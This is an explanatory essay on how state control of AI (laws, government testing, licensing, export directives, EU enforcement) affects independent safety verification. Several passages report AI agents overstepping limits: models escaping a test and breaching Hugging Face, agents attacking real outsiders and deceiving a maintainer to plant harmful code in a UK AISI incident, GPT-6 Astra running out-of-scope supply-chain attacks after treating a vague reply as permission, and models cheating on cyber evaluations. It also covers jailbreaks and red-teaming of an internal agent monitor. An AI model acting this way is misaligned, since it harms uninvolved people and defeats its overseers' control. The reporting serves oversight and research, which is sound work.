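# Whether state control over AI technology supports or undermines safety verification

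## What is safety verification, and what counts as state control?

Safety verification means checking claims about an AI system's safety, or about how a developer built it, using evidence that does not depend on the developer's word. Most of the claims at issue concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop these models. State control is a government's power to own, license, restrict, classify or direct the chips, models or tests that AI depends on. It affects verification because a verifier needs a model to test, computers to run it on and permission to publish, and a government can provide or withhold any of these.

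Developers test their own models, often at length. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that this does not settle whether the models are safe, because developers cannot fully foresee the risks of what they build and must judge whether a product is safe enough while hurrying to sell it. The companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, accepts part of this argument. Its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says that outsiders can help confirm safety claims and add independence of method, but that their assessments complement a company's internal safety work and do not replace it.

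The word "verification" came into AI from auditing and arms control. Auditors use it to mean confirming a specific claim, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training, while people who study arms control use it to mean detecting cheating. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean that nations can detect a breach of an agreement, and assumes throughout that somebody is trying to hide one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) similarly calls an agreement verifiable to the extent that each state in it can tell whether the others comply.

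Current practice falls far short of the arms-control standard. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out deception by the company about something important only at the highest level. They place the best current work at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

### Four kinds of claim

"This model is safe" is too vague to check. In practice it breaks up into narrower claims.

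One kind of safety verification tests what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw. Testers set the model tasks and score its answers. The weak point is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform at its best. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which links government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that without good elicitation a tester can badly misjudge a model's abilities. A low score may reflect the tester's lack of effort rather than the model's lack of ability.

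Safeguards, the measures a developer adds to stop misuse or harmful behaviour, need a different sort of test, because the tester has to attack them. In spring 2026 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, did this covertly to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, all four put up some resistance, including refusals and account suspensions, but the investigators still got usable help with planning an attack from each in under 12 hours. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the trials were too few for statistical significance and should not be used to compare the platforms. One successful attack is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, but a test this small cannot establish how often it does.

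Other claims concern how much compute a developer used, and for what. Compute is the computing power that specialised chips in data centres supply. A law or treaty might cap the size of a training run, measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. To enforce such a cap, a verifier would have to find undeclared data centres as well as forbidden runs inside declared ones, using methods that range from satellite images to on-site inspection. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that outsiders can check today or soon. It does not include a model's inner workings, which current techniques cannot reliably verify to another party.

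The remaining kind of claim is that a developer has reported its incidents. After OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They already knew that an incident had happened, whereas a verifier checking for unreported ones must go through the logs or hear from an insider.

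### Evaluation, audit, inspection and disclosure

People use these four words loosely, and a government that orders one of them has not ordered the rest.

Disclosure is what the developer publishes or files. On its own, it is an unverified claim, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board states that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. Disclosure is useful because it commits the company to a statement that others can later check.

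An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. It produces new evidence, but only about one version of the model. Most outside evaluations of frontier models have been run only through an API, a remote connection for sending inputs and receiving answers, so they show little about how companies use their own models.

An audit looks beyond the model and checks a developer's records, practices and claims against a stated standard. But Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, note that US states and the federal government have not yet fully established or harmonised the criteria.

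In an inspection, the verifier visits the site, as regulators of nuclear power, banking and meat production do. According to Charnock and colleagues, the first such exercise inside a frontier developer took place in March 2026, when one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The categories overlap, since an auditor may run evaluations and may do so on site.

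### Five conditions for a result worth having

1. Access: the verifier can reach the models, records, people or machines that the claim is about, and early enough for the answer to matter. Pre-release access, meaning access before customers get the model, is the usual test of this.
2. Competence: the verifier has the skill, staff, time and computing power to do the work, and to do it again when the model changes.
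3. Independence: the verifier can choose its methods and reach its conclusion without pressure from anyone who gains from the answer.
4. Freedom to report: the verifier can publish what it found, including what the developer or the government would rather it did not.
5. Consequences: somebody with the power to act will act on a bad result, for example by delaying a release or ordering a repair.

A verifier can meet some of these and fail badly on others. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined a joint test of AI agents that the NAAIMES institutes ran in 2025, under the network's earlier name. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, and its staff co-authored the results. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. They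 conclude that taking part in a test does not bring control over it. They would require a verifier to have the freedom to judge and publish, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to keep going.

Hardly anyone disputes that freedom to report should exclude details that would help attackers. For this reason, GAO withheld the prompts and methods its investigators used to get around the safeguards. The difficulty is preventing this exception from being used to hide embarrassing findings as well. Charnock and colleagues propose giving developers a narrow right to redact sensitive details, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and states whether a redaction affects the conclusions.

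In September 2026, California passed SB 813, a law that allows the state to recognise independent verification organisations. Kalkar and colleagues note that it does not require developers to obtain verification from them.

### Independent of whom?

The familiar problem is that evaluators often depend on the developer. Kalkar and colleagues observe that most outside evaluation happens because a company has invited it or is paying for it, and that in both cases the company sets the terms. An evaluator who hopes for access to the company's next model has a reason to be lenient with the current one.

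A government body avoids much of that pressure but may face another kind. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which by October 2026 had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, evaluates frontier models from within the Commerce Department. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, two former officials describe a request that its staff report informally to an office of the White House, and critics worry that the centre may soften its findings in deference to the industry. Supporters told AP that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of that of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A White House official also cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing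 agency officials to move to White House*. The move might therefore make the centre more competent but less independent.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity (2026)* reports that UK AISI's mandate changed twice in 15 months and that members of Parliament have questioned its independence.

State bodies can answer to different branches of government. GAO, for example, works for Congress rather than the president. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that GAO also ran its chatbot tests without the developers' knowledge. GAO therefore had distance from both the White House and the companies, but not from Congress. The senator who had requested the study immediately used it to call for legislation.

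Independence from a rival state is a separate matter. An American inspector in a Chinese data centre would be independent of Beijing, but Washington might gain from a bad finding and from anything else the inspector saw. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this the transparency-security trade-off, because even a data centre's location or capacity could reveal strategic information. A verifier that both governments trust would have to be independent of both, and the Board acknowledges that such a party may be hard to find.

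### Forms of state control, from weaker to stronger

Disclosure rules are the lightest form of state control. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Rules like this improve access. But if the filings go only to officials, a verifier who sees them may not be free to report what they contain.

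In state testing, the government examines the models itself. It can bring in weapons experts, and companies may show a government things they would never show a university. Brundage and colleagues credit tests by UK AISI and CAISI with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. But the state also decides what the public hears, and AP found that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

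Licensing requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model, which gives safety tests consequences that voluntary testing lacks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board sketches one scheme in which a developer would have to notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the companies that rent out compute would confirm the notice before letting the run start. A state can also license the verifiers. A US discussion draft of June 2026 would have made CAISI mainly responsible for licensing them. Such licensing can keep out incompetent verifiers, but it also lets officials drop one whose findings they dislike.

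Export controls restrict foreign countries' or foreign nationals' access to a technology. They can produce records of applications and shipments that show who has bought advanced chips, which are useful evidence for checking claims about compute. Similar restrictions on models can exclude even competent testers if they are foreign or have foreign staff.

Classification makes information secret by law. It lets a few cleared experts test for dangers, such as biological ones, that nobody could responsibly discuss in public, which can increase both their competence and their access. Everyone else is unable to read the results or repeat the tests.

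The strongest form of state control is ownership, in which the state builds the models itself or takes over a company that does. It could then give a verifier of its choosing access to every facility and log, without trade secrets getting in the way. But the developer and the government would be the same party, so a state inspectorate that had been independent of a private company would now be checking its own employer's work.

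### What pressure does to a test result

The harm from losing independence is easy to underestimate, because a tester under pressure may still be right most of the time. The calculation below illustrates this with invented numbers, and it simplifies safety to a yes-or-no matter.

Suppose an outsider thinks at the start that a model is 70% likely to be safe. A tester passes 95% of safe models and wrongly passes 20% of unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 700 are safe and 665 of those pass; 300 are unsafe and 60 of those pass. Of the 725 passes, 665 belong to safe models, so a pass should raise the outsider's belief to about 92%:

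P(safe | pass) = (0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20) ≈ 0.92

If someone pressures the tester into passing 80% of unsafe models, while its accuracy on safe models stays the same, the number of unsafe models that pass rises from 60 to 240. Of the 905 models that now pass, 665 are safe, so a pass raises the outsider's confidence that a model is safe to only about 73%, and the outsider has learned almost nothing.

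Suspicion of pressure does some of the same damage even when there is no pressure. If the outsider thinks the two testers are equally likely to have issued the pass, the figure is about 82%. An honest tester then loses ten points of credibility even though its work is sound, and can regain them only by showing how it did the test or letting someone else repeat it.

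## How can a state's legal powers help independent verifiers?

Testers can show how they did a test, or let someone else repeat it, only if they have access to the model. Most outside testers depend on the developer for that access, and the developer can withdraw it after a result it dislikes. The case for state control starts from this weakness, because a legislature can require developers to give testers access.

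A government can punish a company that gives a private auditor false records. The auditor can quit or refuse to sign off, but it cannot fine the company. A law can also protect employees who report hidden problems, which matters most for unreported incidents because a test of the model will not reveal them.

Governments also know things that other testers do not. To judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, a tester has to know where people who try usually fail, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. OpenAI made a version of this argument in its June 2026 blueprint for a US federal law, which listed classified intelligence, expertise in defending against unconventional weapons and secure computing among the things no company could replicate. Reviewing the blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) agrees that these are real assets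 but points out that model testers cannot easily use them yet. Testers would need security clearances, other agencies would need ways to pass them secret data, and usable arrangements for this do not yet exist.

A government that doesn't compel AI companies has to rely on their cooperation. In Britain, UK AISI tests models by agreement with their developers. At the end of November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human control. He then asked the companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*), but a company could decline both.

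### The EU's powers, from questions to recall

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, which other companies build into many kinds of products. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Office can request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control.

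Enforcement of the EU AI Act starts with Article 91, which lets the Commission require a developer to hand over documents and any other information needed to judge compliance. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

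If the answers are not enough, the Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model under Article 92. That article also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf, which is the most direct help the Act offers to verifiers outside government. In principle, a university team could test a model with the Commission's authority even if the developer would never have invited the team.

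The Commission can then order a developer to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German technology site Heise. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum exceeds €15 million for developers with turnover above €500 million.

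A fine of that size should make a developer careful about what it tells the Commission, provided that officials have a fair chance of spotting a false statement. Imagine a company with a turnover of €20 billion, which could be fined up to €600 million. If officials would catch a false statement 5% of the time, the expected fine is 0.05 × €600 million, or €30 million, and the company might well accept that to avoid delaying an important product. If they would catch it half the time, the expected fine is €300 million. The Act sets the maximum fine, but the chance of detection depends on the Commission's staff and tools, and on who gives it information.

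Some less prominent parts of the EU's enforcement system may matter as much as the fines. The European Commission has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaints tool and a channel through which companies that build on a model can report its developer. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports enforcement and that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is the AI Office's lead scientific adviser.

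So far the Commission has mostly requested information. It sent its first requests in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq gives the 29th. One set covered safety and security, including independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

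It is not entirely clear whether companies were legally required to answer these letters. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, says they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request under the Act's rules for AI systems, although the Office can fine it for a misleading reply. Mondaq mentions no such exception for the models inside those systems, and describes requests for information in general as legally binding.

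*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later went back to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how many safety incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had evaluated a frontier model under Article 92, restricted one or fined a developer over safety. Three campaign groups, with two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, had by then urged EU leaders to use the later steps too. Their open letter noted that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to check them, for instance on compute use and test results.

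### What the American state laws add

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives companies more trust at the outset. As Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Trust but Verify*, developers design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies gain the means to verify the developers' claims. The law is in force, and Khan notes that it carries penalties and protects whistleblowers at AI companies.

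New York and Illinois have followed California's model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 goes further, making annual independent audits mandatory for large developers from 2028.

OpenAI's federal blueprint, which builds on the three state laws, also includes an annual audit. Khan finds a gap in it because the developer writes its own safety framework, reports on its own compliance and decides which passages to redact for security or trade secrecy. The auditor then checks whether the developer followed the framework, so a company could pass by following a weak plan. The same could happen in Illinois if auditors there measure a developer only against its own promises.

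Khan proposes remedies that only a public authority can provide. The law would specify what each report must contain, developers would file a confidential, unredacted version, and an official would settle disputes about redactions. Outside researchers would still see only the public version, but they would know that someone without a stake in the product had read the rest.

Unsettled definitions are another problem, and possibly a worse one. Khan observes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report. The term "critical safety incident" could also go undefined for years. Whistleblowers who report a "severe risk" likewise have weak protection if nobody has defined that term.

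A law intended to strengthen oversight could also weaken existing checks. OpenAI's blueprint would have Congress override state laws on frontier safety once a federal system is in place. Khan warns that Congress could override them immediately, while the federal tests and certified auditors would take years to establish, leaving a period with neither the state laws nor a working federal system. Singer and colleagues think California still has to strengthen its supply of evaluators and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

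### What UK AISI has found and published

The most detailed public evidence from a government tester comes from UK AISI, which has to ask for access. It has published dozens of studies, and some of the findings were unwelcome to the companies whose cooperation it needs.

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute drew together two years of tests. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, reports that testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a general method grew from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement, which the release emphasizes.

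On 21 July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model cheats, by its definition, when it does something off limits or outside the task to reach its goal. Every model it tested tried this at least sometimes, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 12.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This matters for verification because a tester who looks only at scores will credit a model with skills it did not use.

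A week later, one of the institute's own tests went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks that an AI agent tries to break into. The staff ran seven models 122 times. They gave the agents live internet access to let them download tools as a human attacker would. They also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. On 28 July the security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within about an hour the institute had stopped every run.

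Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are not reliable estimates of how often each model misbehaves, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent and some later agents used material that an earlier one had left behind.

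UK AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, although agents with correct instructions sometimes behaved the same way. OpenAI says the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. UK AISI admits that it had not specifically told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders. It also had no monitoring designed to catch such behaviour as it happened, and it cannot yet say how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

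The episode offers evidence both for and against state control. Developers switched off protections for UK AISI, a government institute, that they would probably not switch off for a stranger, and the public learned something about two leading models that ordinary testing could have missed. But the same privileges allowed the institute to expose outsiders to risk. UK AISI published its mistakes, tightened its controls on internet access and said it intended to have METR review the incident independently.

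It then used the incident to design a test of whether OpenAI's next flagship would do the same kind of thing, reported in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). A supply-chain attack slips harmful code into software that other people rely on. The team used a language model to write 100 scenarios in which an agent faces a hard cyber challenge, earlier attempts have failed, and someone seems to have left an internet connection open by accident. Other AI models simulated the network and the people on it, so the agent could not reach anything real. The team ran each scenario five times, with the cyber classifiers off.

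Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed attacks on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, though the GPT-5.5 figure is based on fewer scenarios. Astra often asked for permission first, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as permission.

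Souly and colleagues also took the ten scenarios that had provoked the most misconduct in early testing and added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Astra then acted against outside targets in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50. The clearer instructions helped, but four cases are too few to estimate the remaining rate precisely. The 95% range is about 3% to 19% if the runs are treated as independent, and the true uncertainty is wider because several runs share each scenario.

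The main doubt about the study is whether Astra knew it was in a simulation. The team thinks such awareness may have driven some of the behaviour, but still considers the behaviour concerning. OpenAI's standard safeguards would probably have blocked much of it.

OpenAI had meanwhile announced that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's and UK AISI's results could both be right, because a model can improve overall while getting worse in one situation. OpenAI relied on its own suite of tests, while UK AISI built scenarios around a failure it had already seen. Without UK AISI's test, the public would have had only the account of the company selling the model. UK AISI tested Astra before release but did not publish its results until 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI had begun rolling the model out.

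A government's own specialists can help review the design of safety tests. For a test in December 2026, UK AISI worked with SpecterOps, a US security firm, to build a better-defended simulated company network. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of British intelligence, helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

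UK AISI attached a long list of caveats to the result: the models' safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, one important Windows protection was disabled, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The Centre's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Such specific caveats let other specialists judge how far to trust a result, even if they cannot get the access they would need to repeat it.

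### Government staff, private auditors or an industry body?

UK AISI employs its own testers, while Illinois will rely on auditors from outside government. People disagree about which arrangement works better, and AI companies have their own proposals.

Khan thinks Americans turn to private auditors too quickly. The US government uses private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many services for officials to handle, but that reason barely applies to roughly five frontier developers. Government testers would not depend on fees from the companies they examine, and they could work close to classified data. An existing agency could also probably start sooner than a certified profession that hardly exists. She accepts that a mix of government and private testing may make sense as model versions and internal uses multiply.

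Government testing brings its own conflicts of interest. A competent agency has to hire people from frontier developers, because few others have the skills, and many of these hires may later want to return. Khan would therefore want conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period before they go back. She also questions who writes the tests, because OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its methods with the developers and use measurements that they supply. Industry could then shape what counts as dangerous while the result carried a government's name. She would publish the methods, have others validate them and let the public body decide the final wording.

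Khan's case is strongest when the danger is a lenient auditor paid by the developer, and weaker when it is the government itself, because a country with only government testers has nobody to check them. UK AISI turned to METR after its July incident, which is a small example of why private evaluators are worth having even where the state does most of the testing.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a third arrangement in July 2026. According to TechCentral, it would be a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates US stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would fund the body, and independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before it could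 be sold in the United States, wherever its developer was based. The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed the idea, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point for discussion.

Pooling the money would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor, but the industry as a whole would still be paying and would sit on the board. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects to the voluntary stage. He argues that international standards bodies in finance worked because ignoring them carried real penalties, and that under voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". Hassabis plans to make the tests compulsory, but according to TechCentral, he has not decided how they would be enforced.

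Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with legal power to block unsafe models. He and Hassabis both want tests before release, but they differ mostly on who should hold the authority. Under Amodei's plan, a public agency would be accountable for release decisions from the start.

Tests before release don't cover how a company uses its models internally, but embedded evaluators would. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for a time, as a METR staff member did at Anthropic in March 2026. Anthropic has since pledged to host such evaluators, and OpenAI has said it will match the pledge. Embedded evaluators could get better access than occasional government tests provide. But the arrangement is voluntary, so a company can end it. A law could make the post permanent and stop the company from choosing who fills it.

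### Powers without staff, tools or a veto

Legal power achieves little if the body that holds it cannot run the tests or act on the results. OpenAI's blueprint, for example, would require a CAISI evaluation before the release of the most capable models, but CAISI could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of people or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

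Suppose that CAISI has one team able to evaluate a frontier model, and that each evaluation takes four weeks. The team can evaluate 13 models a year. If five developers each release four models a year, at least seven of the 20 will legally come out without a finished evaluation. Releases tend to bunch together, so the number would be higher in practice. Khan suggests a limited extension when the agency runs late, instead of automatically permitting the release.

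More money would help CAISI, but only up to a point. A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for it, roughly ten times the budget reported in the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Khan expects experts and computers secure enough for classified work to be scarcer than computing power, because companies can pay experts more and testing a model costs far less than training one.

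Europe has legal powers that Britain lacks, but it is less prepared to test models. In September 2026 the Commission was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models itself, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about it, according to etailment. UK AISI had such environments and people who knew how to use them, but no power to demand a model or keep one off the market.

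Neither gap has to be permanent. The British government set up AISI in 2023, and by May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, so a determined government can build a testing team quickly. Legal powers can also help before the team is complete, because officials can demand answers from a company and fine it for false ones. OpenAI's blueprint would require developers to publish CAISI's findings and their own response, which would at least make ignoring a warning embarrassing. Developers would also remain liable for severe harm.

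Khan considers that combination workable for most risks but not for catastrophes, because a court judgment cannot undo one. For those, somebody has to be able to stop the release, as Amodei's agency could. She acknowledges that this would give up an advantage of OpenAI's design, which avoids placing a single government censor between a company and the public. She calls that aim legitimate. A veto would also give the developer, its rivals and the ministers who want the country to win the AI race a reason to interfere with the testers' findings, because a failed test could keep a product worth billions off the market. Nobody gains much by interfering while the findings are only advice.

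## What happens when a government keeps its tests secret and decides on releases?

In 2026 the United States government came close to having a veto over new AI models without a law creating one. The White House set up a voluntary review under its security agencies and kept the rules secret. It also used export law to block two of Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of one of its own. Outsiders saw models withdrawn and later restored, but could rarely find out what the government had tested or what had satisfied it.

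### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Much of the order concerns defending computer systems against AI-assisted attacks, but its third section gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) 60 days to build a review process for frontier models.

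The agencies had to develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. The NSA's director consults other officials and then decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting AI by risk are public. The benchmark measures only cyber skills, so a model would not become covered for being good at helping someone build a biological weapon.

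The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to the trusted partners, though short accounts of the order often describe them as 30 days before release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public does.

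The section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models. This is a limited assurance because it covers only what that section authorises. The government kept its other powers over AI companies and used one of them ten days later.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were Anthropic's most advanced models. In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Anthropic said at the launch that narrower methods would exist and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually.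 It therefore kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and stop attacks.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. As CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic switched the models off for everybody to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign.

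Much of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from the company it acted against. The directive cited national security authorities, and Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Acting fast on such a report is defensible, because hundreds of millions of people could use the model, officials may have had intelligence they could not put in a letter, and a narrow bypass can be the first sign of a broader one. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staff member who says he is not speaking for OpenAI, harshly criticizes how the administration acted but calls its security concerns legitimate.

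Anthropic said that the letter contained no details and that officials had described the evidence only orally. It had reviewed a demonstration of the bypass and a report that it believed had prompted the directive. It concluded that the model had found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. It argued that recalling a model over something this small would stop essentially all new releases if the government applied the same standard to every company. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion.

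Outsiders could check parts of this account. UK AISI and the private testers knew whether Anthropic had described their work correctly. Anyone with the report could have run GPT-5.5 on the same software to see whether it found the same flaws. But Fable 5 was offline, so customers could no longer run it for comparison. Outsiders could not check the government's claim at all, because officials had not given even Anthropic their evidence in writing and had not published the level of risk that would justify a recall.

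Export law was also an odd tool for the problem. It controls who may use a technology, but the bypass was a defect in the product that an American criminal could have exploited as easily as a foreign one. The directive dealt with that danger only because Anthropic went further than it required.

The government withdrew the directive on 30 June, after Anthropic had added new safeguards and CAISI had tested them. De Mooy (2026) puts the shutdown at 19 days in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. CAISI had by then been told not to publish its assessments, so the public learned that the new safeguards had satisfied the government but not what they had withstood in testing.

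An earlier case suggests why the missing standard matters. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in April, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI released the model and said it had fixed the problem, but UK AISI disclosed that it had not been able to test the final version properly. On Anthropic's account, the government recalled Fable 5 over a narrower weakness than the one found in GPT-5.5. There may be a good explanation for the difference in treatment, such as OpenAI's fix or something in the intelligence. But there was also hostility between the government and Anthropic, because in February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. If the government had published a standard, outsiders could at least have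 asked whether it was applying that standard evenly.

### Was the review really voluntary?

Later in June, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of American companies at the government's request. De Mooy says the restriction lasted two weeks. She adds that by early August roughly 100 organisations had been approved for access to frontier models, and that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

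When Trump signed the order, the newsletter Hyperdimensional argued that it amounted to compulsory licensing, and it treats these two cases as confirmation. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order a voluntary framework with mandatory implications. De Mooy points out that the government has no statutory authority to make companies hand over their models under the framework. She thinks the companies probably decided that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

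OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best products overnight, and this very likely affected its answer to the government's request about GPT-5.6. The request was not a licensing requirement, however, and OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to go slowly with the model.

Hyperdimensional also claimed that the administration did not know what would make it comfortable with a broad release, and would keep refusing until it had a standard. This was too pessimistic, since Fable 5 was cleared and GPT-5.6's restriction had ended before officials finished the framework at the end of July. Officials were evidently satisfied with less than a finished standard, perhaps a test by CAISI or simply a negotiation. It is hard to say whether a verifier should worry more about a fixed but secret rule or about officials deciding without a rule.

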